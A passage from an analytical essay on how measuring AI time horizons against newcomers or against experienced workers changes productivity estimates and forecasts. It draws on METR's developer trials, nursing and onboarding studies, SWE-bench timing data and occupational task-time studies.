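Among permanent nurses, an extra year of average experience on the same unit shortened patients' stays by 1.33%. Experience elsewhere in the hospital, or in nursing generally, made no detectable difference. Bartel and colleagues also estimated the effect of moving a tenth of all nursing hours from nurses in their first year on the unit to more experienced ones. Stays become 0.7% shorter if the replacements have one to two years on the unit, and 2.5% shorter if they have nine to ten. Extrapolated to all nursing hours, these estimates imply that a unit staffed entirely by first-year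 nurses would keep patients 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as one staffed entirely by the more experienced nurses, though no real unit changed its staff so completely from one month to the next.

In *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital*, Kelly, Propper and Zaranko reached a different conclusion about which experience matters. They studied deaths among hospital patients and found that shortages of nurses with more hospital-specific experience were harmful, but that experience with a particular location or team had no clear benefit. Both studies suggest that knowing the workplace helps, but their findings differ on whether nurses need to know the hospital or the unit.

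### Comparing the effects

| Workers | Comparison | Slowdown factor | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers on METR's code | Contractors and maintainers, on one small issue | 5 to 18 | Mostly context |
| Programmers in experiments | Slower and faster half of a group | About 2 | Mostly skill |
| Developers at Microsoft | New hires and existing employees | Unknown; several weeks to catch up | Context and skill together |
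| Windshield installers | First month and one year later | 1.5 | Context, skill and practice together |
| Heart surgeons | Fewer or more recent operations at the same hospital | None; deaths fell by about a fifth with 18 more operations | Mostly context |
| Surgical teams | One standard deviation less familiarity between surgeon and scrub nurse | 1.02 to 1.03 for a two-hour operation | Familiarity with one colleague |
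| Hospital nurses | First-year nurses and nurses with 1 to 10 years on the unit | 1.1 to 1.3, by extrapolation | Mostly context |

METR's factor is by far the largest, but it is the only one that comes from giving outsiders and incumbents the same single task. The nearest equivalent is the result for contract nurses, whose extra hours had less than a quarter of the effect of those worked by permanent staff. That result isn't in the table because it measures how an added hour affects a patient's stay, not how long a nurse takes.

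### Why a month's output differs less than one task

A newcomer can take 12 times as long on one task and still produce most of a colleague's monthly output. One reason is that context matters for only part of a job. An installer still has to drive to the customer, and knowing the company doesn't shorten the journey. Let c be the share of an incumbent's time that goes to tasks requiring context, and let newcomers take k times as long on those tasks and the usual time on everything else. Their overall slowdown factor is then:

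1 − c + ck

With c = 0.05 and k = 12, the result is 1.55, almost the same as the factor for windshield installers. In a 40-hour week, the incumbent would spend two hours on the tasks that need context. The newcomer would spend 24 hours on those tasks and 62 hours on all the week's work.

Newcomers also reuse what they learn. On the first of METR's issues, the contractor needed 81 minutes and the maintainer 5, a difference of 76 minutes. Imagine that the contractor stayed and fixed 20 issues of the same size:

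| How much of the 76 minutes recurs with each issue | Contractor's time for 20 issues | Maintainer's time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 min | 100 min | 1.8 |
| Half | 898 min | 100 min | 9 |
| All | 1,620 min | 100 min | 16 |

Windshield fitting is probably closer to the first row, because the method changes little from one car to the next. Fixing bugs in a complicated program may be closer to the second row, since each bug can involve a part of the code that the contractor hasn't seen. METR gave its contractors too few issues for us to tell how quickly the gap narrows.

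Managers and colleagues often give new employees easier tasks, answer their questions and check their work, which can hide some of the remaining gap. At Microsoft, new hires matched existing employees first in the number of changes they submitted, then in the number of lines they changed, and last in the number of files they changed, because working across more files requires a broader understanding of the code. Someone who counted only submitted changes would have concluded too early that the new hires had caught up. Output figures also usually omit the time colleagues spend helping.

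These differences limit the use of METR's factor outside software. It is a plausible guide when an outsider is given one small task that depends on an organisation's private knowledge and has nobody to ask. Applying it to every task in an occupation would assume that each depends on context as heavily as fixing a bug in METR's analysis code. For a new employee's output over the first few months, a factor between 1 and 2 fits the evidence better, at least in routine work such as fitting windshields. Shaw and Lazear expect learning to take longer and matter more in complex jobs.

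Even within that range, one slowdown factor won't suit every occupation. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of firms about their workers' productivity. Previous experience made up for only part of what people learn in the job itself, and the size of that part varied substantially between jobs. An analyst who wants a factor for bookkeepers or paralegals would therefore need to time both newcomers and established workers in those jobs, on single tasks and over several months.

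## Whether AI helps newcomers more than experienced workers

Newcomers take longer than experienced workers, so there is more time for AI to save. AI may also give newcomers much of what they lack, such as an explanation of an unfamiliar tool, without providing the unwritten knowledge that makes experienced workers fast. If so, AI should help workers less as they gain context, and a time horizon measured on newcomers would overstate how much the same system helps experienced workers.

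Suppose a worker gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the result is no use. The share of time the worker saves is:

p − r / t

- p is the chance that the agent's result is usable.
- r is the time the worker spends on prompting, waiting and checking.
- t is the time the worker would need without AI.

As in the earlier cost example, checking takes a larger share of a fast worker's time. With p = 0.4 and r = 30 minutes, an incumbent who needs one hour takes 10% longer with AI, while a newcomer who needs five hours saves 30%. But an incumbent may also write better instructions, and if that raised p to 0.8, the incumbent would save 30% too. Trials are needed to find out which effect is larger.

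### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had about as much context as anyone could. They had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years, and each had made about 1,500 recorded changes to the code. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines.

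The developers listed real issues from their projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the issues took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

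| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate after the work | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

To get the measured result, Becker and colleagues compared issues that the developers had expected to be equally long:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

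- T is the time the issue took.
- A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise.
- F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI.
- ε is whatever the forecast and the AI rule don't explain.

The change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Adjusting for the forecasts matters because the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder issues to AI. Without that adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

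The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it didn't pick the right place to make edits. Another pointed out that the model lacked the information needed to identify which line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

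AI can slow developers down even if it sometimes succeeds, so the trial's slowdown is compatible with either baseline and can't show which is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. For an issue that takes a maintainer two hours, METR's curve predicts a 36% chance of success if the maintainer's time is the right measure, and 12% if the right measure is the time of a contractor who takes five times as long. By the formula above, handing over the whole issue would save the maintainer time only if prompting and checking took less than 43 minutes in the first case or 15 minutes in the second.

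### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For the later half of the issues, the developers also rated their familiarity with the work before the coin flip. As the inference predicts, AI slowed them more on types of task they knew well and on issues they could complete without looking things up.

Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate, and the sample was small for such a comparison. If individual times were as noisy as in the whole trial, and the tasks were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar, the effect of AI would have had to differ between the two groups by a factor of about 1.5 to stand out clearly from chance. The difference would be about that large if, for example, AI lengthened familiar tasks by 40% and shortened unfamiliar ones by 10%.

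The ratings also provide little evidence about context. Everyone in the trial knew the project, and the questions covered the type of task and the need for documentation, which are closer to practice and general knowledge. One developer had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points when programmers record or share changes, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. But how Git hooks work is general knowledge that anyone can look up. On another issue, Cursor found a helper function that the developer hadn't known was in their own project, so AI can supply some context to an experienced worker, at least when the information is in the files.

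### What changed by early 2026

METR described the 19% slowdown in its *Progress Report* (2025) as a snapshot of early-2025 AI, and it soon went out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
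|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, down nearly a third from 1.19, although the earlier figure includes six people who didn't return.

The recruits were new to the study but already knew their code, so this isn't a comparison of newcomers with incumbents. But some of their projects were smaller and less mature, and developers on such projects probably rely less on unwritten knowledge. If the inference is right, AI should then have sped up the recruits more, but their estimated speed-up was smaller. The gap could easily be noise, because one this large would appear about a third of the time even if AI helped both groups equally.

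METR doesn't trust either figure from the second experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

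Holding back even one task can change the result a lot. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 18. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial records a saving of only 10%. The omitted tasks may also be the ones the developer knows least about, since AI seemed most useful on these in the first trial. In that case the experiment would understate the difference that the inference predicts.

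METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) refers to "material acceleration" from newer models and calls this trial method unreliable. METR is considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI instead. Developers could then no longer choose tasks to suit the condition, but more might refuse to join. Other options are shorter, better-paid experiments, questionnaires, records of how people use agents, and fixed tasks set by METR.

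### Junior and senior staff

Larger trials have included staff with a wider range of experience. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. The companies gave a random subset of these developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Access to it increased the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

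*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a developer working with AI in a large company, describes these gains as concentrated among junior developers, with little or no measurable speed-up for senior developers who knew their codebase. This fits the inference better than anything in METR's second experiment. But a count of completed tasks doesn't measure time, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead people to split the same work into more pieces. Junior and senior developers also tend to get different work, so the difference in gains may partly reflect which tasks suit the assistant.

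The pattern also appears outside software. Becker and colleagues cite several studies that found larger gains for less experienced workers, including *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. The reason may be different in customer support. If an assistant learns from an employer's past conversations, it can give new recruits what experienced colleagues have worked out about that employer's products and customers. Experienced staff would still benefit less, but because they already have the context the AI supplies rather than because the AI lacks it.

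Differences in skill can produce the same pattern even when a task requires no prior context. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a simple web server from scratch. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 56% faster than those without it, and less experienced developers gained more. There was no existing codebase to learn, so familiarity with one can't explain the difference. Skill could also explain part of the gap between junior and senior staff at the three companies.

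More programming practice doesn't always mean a smaller benefit from AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. AI cut the time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code-related work were faster with AI. Those hours indicate general programming practice, and a contractor can have as much of that as a maintainer.

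Trials with the assistants available up to early 2025 therefore mostly support the prediction that experienced workers gain less. They are much weaker evidence that context is the cause, because nobody assigned context at random. Juniors also differ from seniors in skill, in the tasks they receive and perhaps in their willingness to rely on AI.

AI may also save newcomers time partly by adding to experienced workers' load. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites research in which AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, most of which fell to experienced core developers. Suppose AI saves a newcomer two hours on a change but adds half an hour to a maintainer's review. A trial that timed only the newcomer would measure a saving of two hours, but the team would save only an hour and a half. If the maintainer is five times as productive as the newcomer, the extra half-hour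 is equivalent to two and a half hours of the newcomer's time, and the team is worse off.

### Developers new to the code

If AI is especially useful to people without context, it should help developers who have never seen a codebase. Two small experiments tested this.

In *ChatGPT*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked ten advanced students with some industry experience to repair the registration feature of an unfamiliar program. The program had 35,000 lines in 227 files, and the repair required changes to five files. The students had up to three hours, in sessions held between February and May 2025. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who could search the web but not use AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about one time in four.

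ChatGPT also didn't reliably make up for what the students didn't know. Nine of the ten got stuck at some point. AI helped some of them recover, but in other cases it kept them stuck or caused the problem.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add two features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students worked faster with GitHub Copilot, and their code passed more tests. But they all added the first feature without Copilot and the second with it. When they started the second, they had spent up to half an hour working in the code, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity.

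Even with that head start, the students scored no better on questions about how the application worked. A new employee, unlike a contractor who leaves after one repair, needs to understand the code for the next repair that AI can't do. If employees who rely on AI gain context more slowly, they could be faster in their first weeks but remain newcomers for longer. Half-hour sessions are too short to show whether that happens.

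AI may help people more with unfamiliar tools than with unfamiliar code. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), many participants struggled with technologies they hadn't used before, and AI assistance made it easier to get started. METR's contractors also lost time on unfamiliar tools such as DVC, which the models could already use.

Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues included anyone who already knew the code. Their studies suggest that AI helps newcomers, but don't show whether it helps them more than it would help a maintainer making the same change. A direct test would give maintainers and newcomers the same issues and randomly assign who in each group could use AI.

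### Current agents

Better agents could shrink the difference in time saved between newcomers and incumbents without closing it. In the opening example, if the agent's success rate rises from 40% to 90%, the incumbent saves 40% of their time and the newcomer saves 80%. If prompting and checking then take 6 minutes instead of 30, the savings are 80% and 88%. Results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much experience matters now, especially if people no longer check the agent's work closely.

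Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a trial, begun in March 2026, that gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, a coding agent. Over the following six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than researchers in a control group but did not submit or post more papers, though six months is short for academic publishing. The participants were experienced researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, so they count as both experienced workers and newcomers.

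The same project shows why comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with. Similarly, the developers who refused to join METR's second experiment may have been the ones who benefited most from AI.

METR has since piloted the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps relative to working without AI. Assigning the task solves the selection problem, because participants can't hold back work they would rather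 do with AI. But a task that METR chooses is presumably new to most participants, so they are low-context workers again and the design makes incumbents harder to study.

Surveys can reach people doing their own jobs. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that gain and acknowledged that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

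Experienced workers may also use AI mainly for work outside their usual expertise. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work, and warns that these can differ substantially. A database specialist might save little time on databases but use an agent to build a web page they would once have left to a colleague. Timing only their database work would understate AI's value to them, and the time saved on the web page would overstate how much AI speeds up their old job.

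METR faced the baseline problem when it estimated time savings from the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI. METR warns that people usually do tasks they specialise in and need less time than such an engineer, so the estimates probably overstate the savings. For example, if an hour of work with Claude Code would have taken the engineer five hours without AI, the estimated speed-up is fivefold, but a specialist who would have needed only two hours gets a twofold speed-up.

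## Whether the gap closes on longer tasks and what that does to forecasts

Forecasters use time horizons mainly to predict when AI will reach milestones, such as the first system that can do a month's work. An experienced worker gets more done in a month than a newcomer, so the milestone comes later if it is defined by an experienced worker's month. How much later depends on whether newcomers are slower by the same factor on long tasks as on the short ones METR has compared.

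### The delay from a constant factor

Kwa and colleagues argue that long-range forecasts depend much more on how fast horizons grow than on their level. In their example, o1's horizon of 39 minutes is eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. With a doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings take 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, horizons would reach a month another 4.8 years later, but if o1's horizon were really half as long, the delay would be only one doubling, or 0.6 years.

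The same reasoning suggests that the choice of baseline hardly matters. Suppose newcomers take k times as long as incumbents on every task. Every horizon is then k times shorter in incumbents' time, and AI systems need log₂ k more doublings to reach any given length:

delay = D × log₂ k

- D is the doubling time.
- k is the slowdown factor.

| Slowdown factor | Delay if D is 3.6 months (the latest figure) | Delay if D is 6.8 months (the 2019–2025 trend) |
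|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 24 months |
| 18 | 15 months | 28 months |

At the current pace, measuring horizons in incumbents' time delays every milestone by 8 to 15 months if k is in METR's range of 5 to 18. If the best systems had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around July 2027. In incumbents' time, it will reach 167 hours around March 2028 if k is 5, and around October 2028 if k is 18.

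That delay is small beside the 4.8 years in the o1 example, but the milestone there was eight doublings away. A month is only two doublings from 40 hours, so doubling the doubling time would now add about seven months to the wait, which is less than a slowdown factor of 5 adds. The current time horizon matters more relative to the growth rate as a milestone gets closer, so the baseline has become more important to forecasts of month-long work than it was in 2025.

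Delays from separate adjustments also add up. The horizon at 80% success is about a fifth as long as the horizon at 50%, which adds another eight months. If k is 12, AI should therefore be able to do work that takes an incumbent a month, with 80% reliability, about 21 months later than the headline trend implies.

The formula assumes steady growth, but Kwa and colleagues think that AI systems with horizons of tens of hours will probably automate a substantial part of AI research, which would shorten the doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the extra doublings for k = 18 would take under 13 months instead of 15. They also note that an AI system able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. This would be true for any baseline, so k would matter less and less as a trend approached that point.

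There is some evidence that AI performance improves at similar rates even where its level differs. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, though with very different time horizons. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or no way to check an answer. Each extra feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves.

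These results make a constant factor plausible but don't test it. No task had more than eight of the 16 features, and a messy task may not require knowledge of a particular employer. ErnestScribbler's checks of the doubling time don't test it either, because they all started from METR's existing times. Replacing newcomers with incumbents could change the times of short and long tasks by different proportions, which would also change the doubling time.

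### Six issues from SWE-bench Verified

METR has one set of timings that covers both short and long issues. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are annotators' estimates. The annotators sorted each issue into one of four time ranges by estimating how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Such an engineer would have more context than METR's contractors but much less than someone who has maintained the project for years.

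METR needed a single number for each issue, so it took the geometric midpoint of each range. For issues rated at under 15 minutes, it counted from 1 minute to 15, which gives 3.9 minutes. It then had contractors attempt six of the issues:

| Annotators' range | Midpoint | Contractors' times | Contractors' average | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four issues) | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min | 32.9 min | 8.4 |
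| 1 to 4 hours (two issues) | 120 min | Between 2 and 3 hours | 131.6 min | 1.1 |

The gap nearly disappears on the longer issues. To see what that would do to a forecast, suppose that contractors' times follow a power law:

contractor's time = a × (incumbent's time)^γ

If γ is 1, the slowdown factor is always a. If γ is below 1, the factor shrinks as tasks get longer. The two rows of the table give:

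γ = ln(131.6 / 32.9) / ln(120 / 3.9) = 1.39 / 3.43 = 0.40

A task that takes an incumbent twice as long then takes a contractor only 2^0.40 = 1.32 times as long. So whenever a horizon grows by a factor of 1.32 in contractors' time, it doubles in incumbents' time. That takes only γ times as long as a full doubling:

doubling time in incumbents' time = γ × doubling time in contractors' time

On METR's own tasks, the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. Multiplying that by 0.40 gives 58 days. When METR used the annotators' times on SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, fairly close to the 58 days.

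The horizons of individual models support the same conclusion. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The horizon therefore grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which implies a γ of 0.44. This estimate doesn't use the six contractor comparisons, but it would also be low if models had simply improved faster at the kind of issue in SWE-bench than at METR's tasks.

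These estimates are illustrative, because six issues are too few to establish a value for γ. The 3.9 minutes is the middle of a range. If an informed engineer would have needed 10 minutes for each of the four easy issues, γ would be 0.56 and the doubling time 80 days. The contractors' times for those issues also differ tenfold, so four other issues from the same range could have given quite a different average.

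The curve also fails on longer tasks. With γ at 0.40, a is about 19 minutes, and contractors would take as long as people who know the code on a task of about 2 hours 20 minutes. On anything longer, contractors would be faster.

Annotators' errors would also tend to produce a low γ, even if the true slowdown factor were constant. The lowest range includes issues that annotators wrongly thought were quick. Contractors take much longer than the rating on those issues, so the gap looks widest on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They think the annotators' times were least accurate for the easiest issues, which made weak models' horizons too short and progress too steep. Timing maintainers on the same issues would show how much of the gap comes from annotators' errors and how much from context.

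### What context is worth on a month-long task

A simpler argument for a shrinking gap came up in 2025, in replies to an essay that had applied METR's 5-to-18-fold range to month-long projects. On METR's own code, maintainers used months of accumulated knowledge to make a five-minute fix. A newcomer with a month of work to do can acquire that knowledge and then do the work. The whole job might take two months, or six in an especially difficult field, but not 5 to 18 months. On this view, already having the context makes a month-long task 2 to 4 times faster, and on some tasks it saves hardly any time.

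METR's internal issues fit this argument reasonably well. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, although one of the issues took the maintainer four times as long as the others. The extra time looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes, spent getting the software running and finding the right files, than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. But three of the four issues took maintainers five minutes each, so these data are weak evidence for one pattern over the other.

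The delay formula still works if k depends on the length of the milestone. The table compares three assumptions, using a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the middle row, the slowdown factor follows a power law, falling from 12 on METR's issues, which took maintainers 7 minutes on average, to 3 on a month of work.

| Assumption | Delay for tasks that take an incumbent 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
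| Constant factor of 12 | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| Factor that falls from 12 to 3 | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Fixed cost of 80 minutes | 4 months | Under 1 month | About a day |

In the middle row, γ is 0.81, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 2.9 months in incumbents' time. That is a much smaller change than one would expect from the SWE-bench issues. Going from seven-minute tasks to month-long ones takes more than ten doublings, so even a fourfold fall in k over that range adds little to each doubling. Moderate changes in the gap therefore have fairly little effect on the growth rate, though they can still move the date of a particular milestone by months.

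But long tasks in real jobs may need more context as well as more time. Someone who spends a month replacing a company's billing system has to know which customers have special terms, why the last attempt failed and whose approval they need. If they get one of these wrong in the first week, they may have to redo the next two weeks of work. The extra time a newcomer needs would then grow with the length of the project, and if it grew in proportion, k would be constant.

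If the gap instead widens on long tasks, as Witkin suspects, γ is above 1, but the growth rate again changes only modestly. If k rose from 12 on seven-minute tasks to 24 on month-long tasks, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 3.9. The month-long milestone would move more, because a factor of 24 delays it by 16 to 17 months.

The gap could also stay constant across short tasks and shrink on longer ones. A contractor on a one-hour task has little time to learn anything that would speed up the rest of it, so short tasks may all carry about the same penalty. If the penalty starts to fall only on tasks of several days, the trend so far would not show it, and horizons measured in incumbents' time would start to grow faster at about the task lengths that AI systems have now reached.

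Nobody has timed both newcomers and experienced workers on month-long projects, so the factor of 2 to 4 is an informed guess. Evidence on new employees makes it more plausible than a factor of 12. New developers at Microsoft often matched their colleagues' output within several weeks, so a newcomer with a one-month project would probably lose weeks rather than most of a year. But they took longer to build a network of working contacts, so the gap could stay larger on projects that depend on knowing whom to ask.

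An AI system that performs well by a newcomer's standard might reach an experienced worker's level by learning on the job. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly for this reason. New hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might acquire context as they do and then handle work that depends on it. According to the source they cite, however, onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. The system would also need access to what a new hire sees and hears.

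### Giving agents the missing context

In spring 2025, soon after METR published its paper, one AI researcher predicted that horizons would rise sharply above the trend if agents had access to the material that employees learn from: chat threads, emails, plans, meeting records and the history of earlier work. Maintainers had a roughly tenfold advantage on METR's code, and the researcher attributed most of it to earlier onboarding. Agents start without that advantage because nobody gives them this material. Some of it is in formats that suit people better than software, and companies worry about security.

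People take months to absorb this material, but a model can read it very quickly. Once companies provide it, agents should get most of the benefit employees get, and possibly more, since no employee can remember ten thousand emails. The first documents would help most, so the predicted pattern was a sharp rise followed by slower gains. METR's trend would not show the rise if METR kept using only tasks that need little context.

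Horizons grew faster than the old trend soon afterwards, beginning with o3. This doesn't confirm the mechanism, because METR measured the growth on self-contained tasks, where there was no company knowledge to supply. Better evidence comes from the small 2025 study, in which developers using an agent resolved 64% of issues when they gave it expert knowledge and 29% when they didn't. On METR's curve, with the same steepness as before, that difference has the same effect as making a task 5.6 times shorter. If it wasn't due to chance, it is equivalent to nearly nine months of progress at the current pace.

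OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents at work inside a company. Their success rate on researchers' own requests generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. The agents seem to have picked up some of what experienced staff know. Colleagues describe them as excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Fewer researchers now attend the office hours where teams help with such problems, one team has stopped holding them, and posts in a main internal support channel have declined.

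Knowing how the internal systems work is the kind of context METR's contractors lacked, so this supports the prediction. But the models also improved during those months, and OpenAI didn't compare agents that had the company's material with agents that didn't. People also still gave a good deal of direction, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

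According to later OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that runs finished models). A 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon at a little under three hours, about a fourteenth of the work-week horizon that METR reported in the same month.

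That ratio falls within METR's range for the slowdown factor, which could easily be a coincidence. In its September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by estimated human completion time but did not specify whether the human already knew the company's systems. If the estimates are for a colleague who did, the internal horizon is in incumbents' time, and the change of baseline alone would produce a gap of this size. If they are for a newcomer, the gap must have another cause, such as vaguer instructions or stricter judgments of success.

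Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success and argues that it is growing. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate METR-style horizons for the models in use at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If missing context caused the whole gap, Naam's result would be evidence against both a constant slowdown factor and a shrinking one.

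Much of the gap probably has other causes. If OpenAI's task lengths are in incumbents' time, METR's range of 5 to 18 would reduce the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Impossible requests could explain most of what remains. If 15% of researchers' requests can't be done, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter on METR's curve. The same 15% would affect a 50% horizon much less.

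The growth of the gap is harder to explain this way, since a fixed share of impossible requests would not make it widen so steadily. A change in the work might explain it. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improve, so a three-hour request in October may have been harder than a three-hour request in June. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks contain no company knowledge for an agent to use.

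## Which baseline occupational studies use and how to convert between them

O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so researchers get task times from experienced workers, freelancers or language models. None of the six studies compared here timed people at work, and they differ in whose time they report.

### Six sources of task times

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the times closest to an incumbent's. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks and reported how long each takes in real life. They had 14 years' experience on average, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected errors in the times.

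A second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 240 projects, most of them finished work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The people who did the projects reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project. These freelancers knew their trade well, with an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs, but freelancers often know little about a client's business, so their position is similar to that of METR's contractors.

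The broadest survey is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), which has results for 6,648 of an initial 11,536 O*NET tasks. GPT-5 wrote short scenarios for each task. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then graded five AI answers to a scenario and estimated how long the work would take.

The other three studies rely on models. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) asked a model only which of two tasks takes a typical worker longer, and calculated durations from the answers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) had seven models judge whether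 AI could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes, and used no durations. It scored each occupation by weighting its tasks by their share of working time.

| Study | Whose time | How the study obtained it | Check against recorded times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experienced professionals, on their own work | Self-reports, with corrections by reviewers | None |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Freelancers who did the projects | Self-reports, for 84% of projects | Average is similar to that of 275 other Upwork jobs |
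| Mertens and colleagues | People with six months or more in the occupation | Their estimates for a written scenario | None |
| Anthropic | Claude's users, whose experience is unknown | A model's estimates | Correlation with times for software tickets |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A typical worker in the occupation | A model's rankings, fitted to a seven-hour day | None; workers ranked the same tasks |
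| Mouchel and colleagues | Incumbents, for shares of working time only | O*NET's survey of how often they do each task | None |

### Why a good correlation doesn't identify the baseline

Only Anthropic checked individual estimates against recorded times. According to METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Claude's estimates for software tickets had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with recorded times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which would make an occupation's tasks look more alike in length than they are.

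METR got a higher correlation, 0.83, between a model's estimates and 34 made by its own staff. But the staff were also estimating, mostly from transcripts of their own work.

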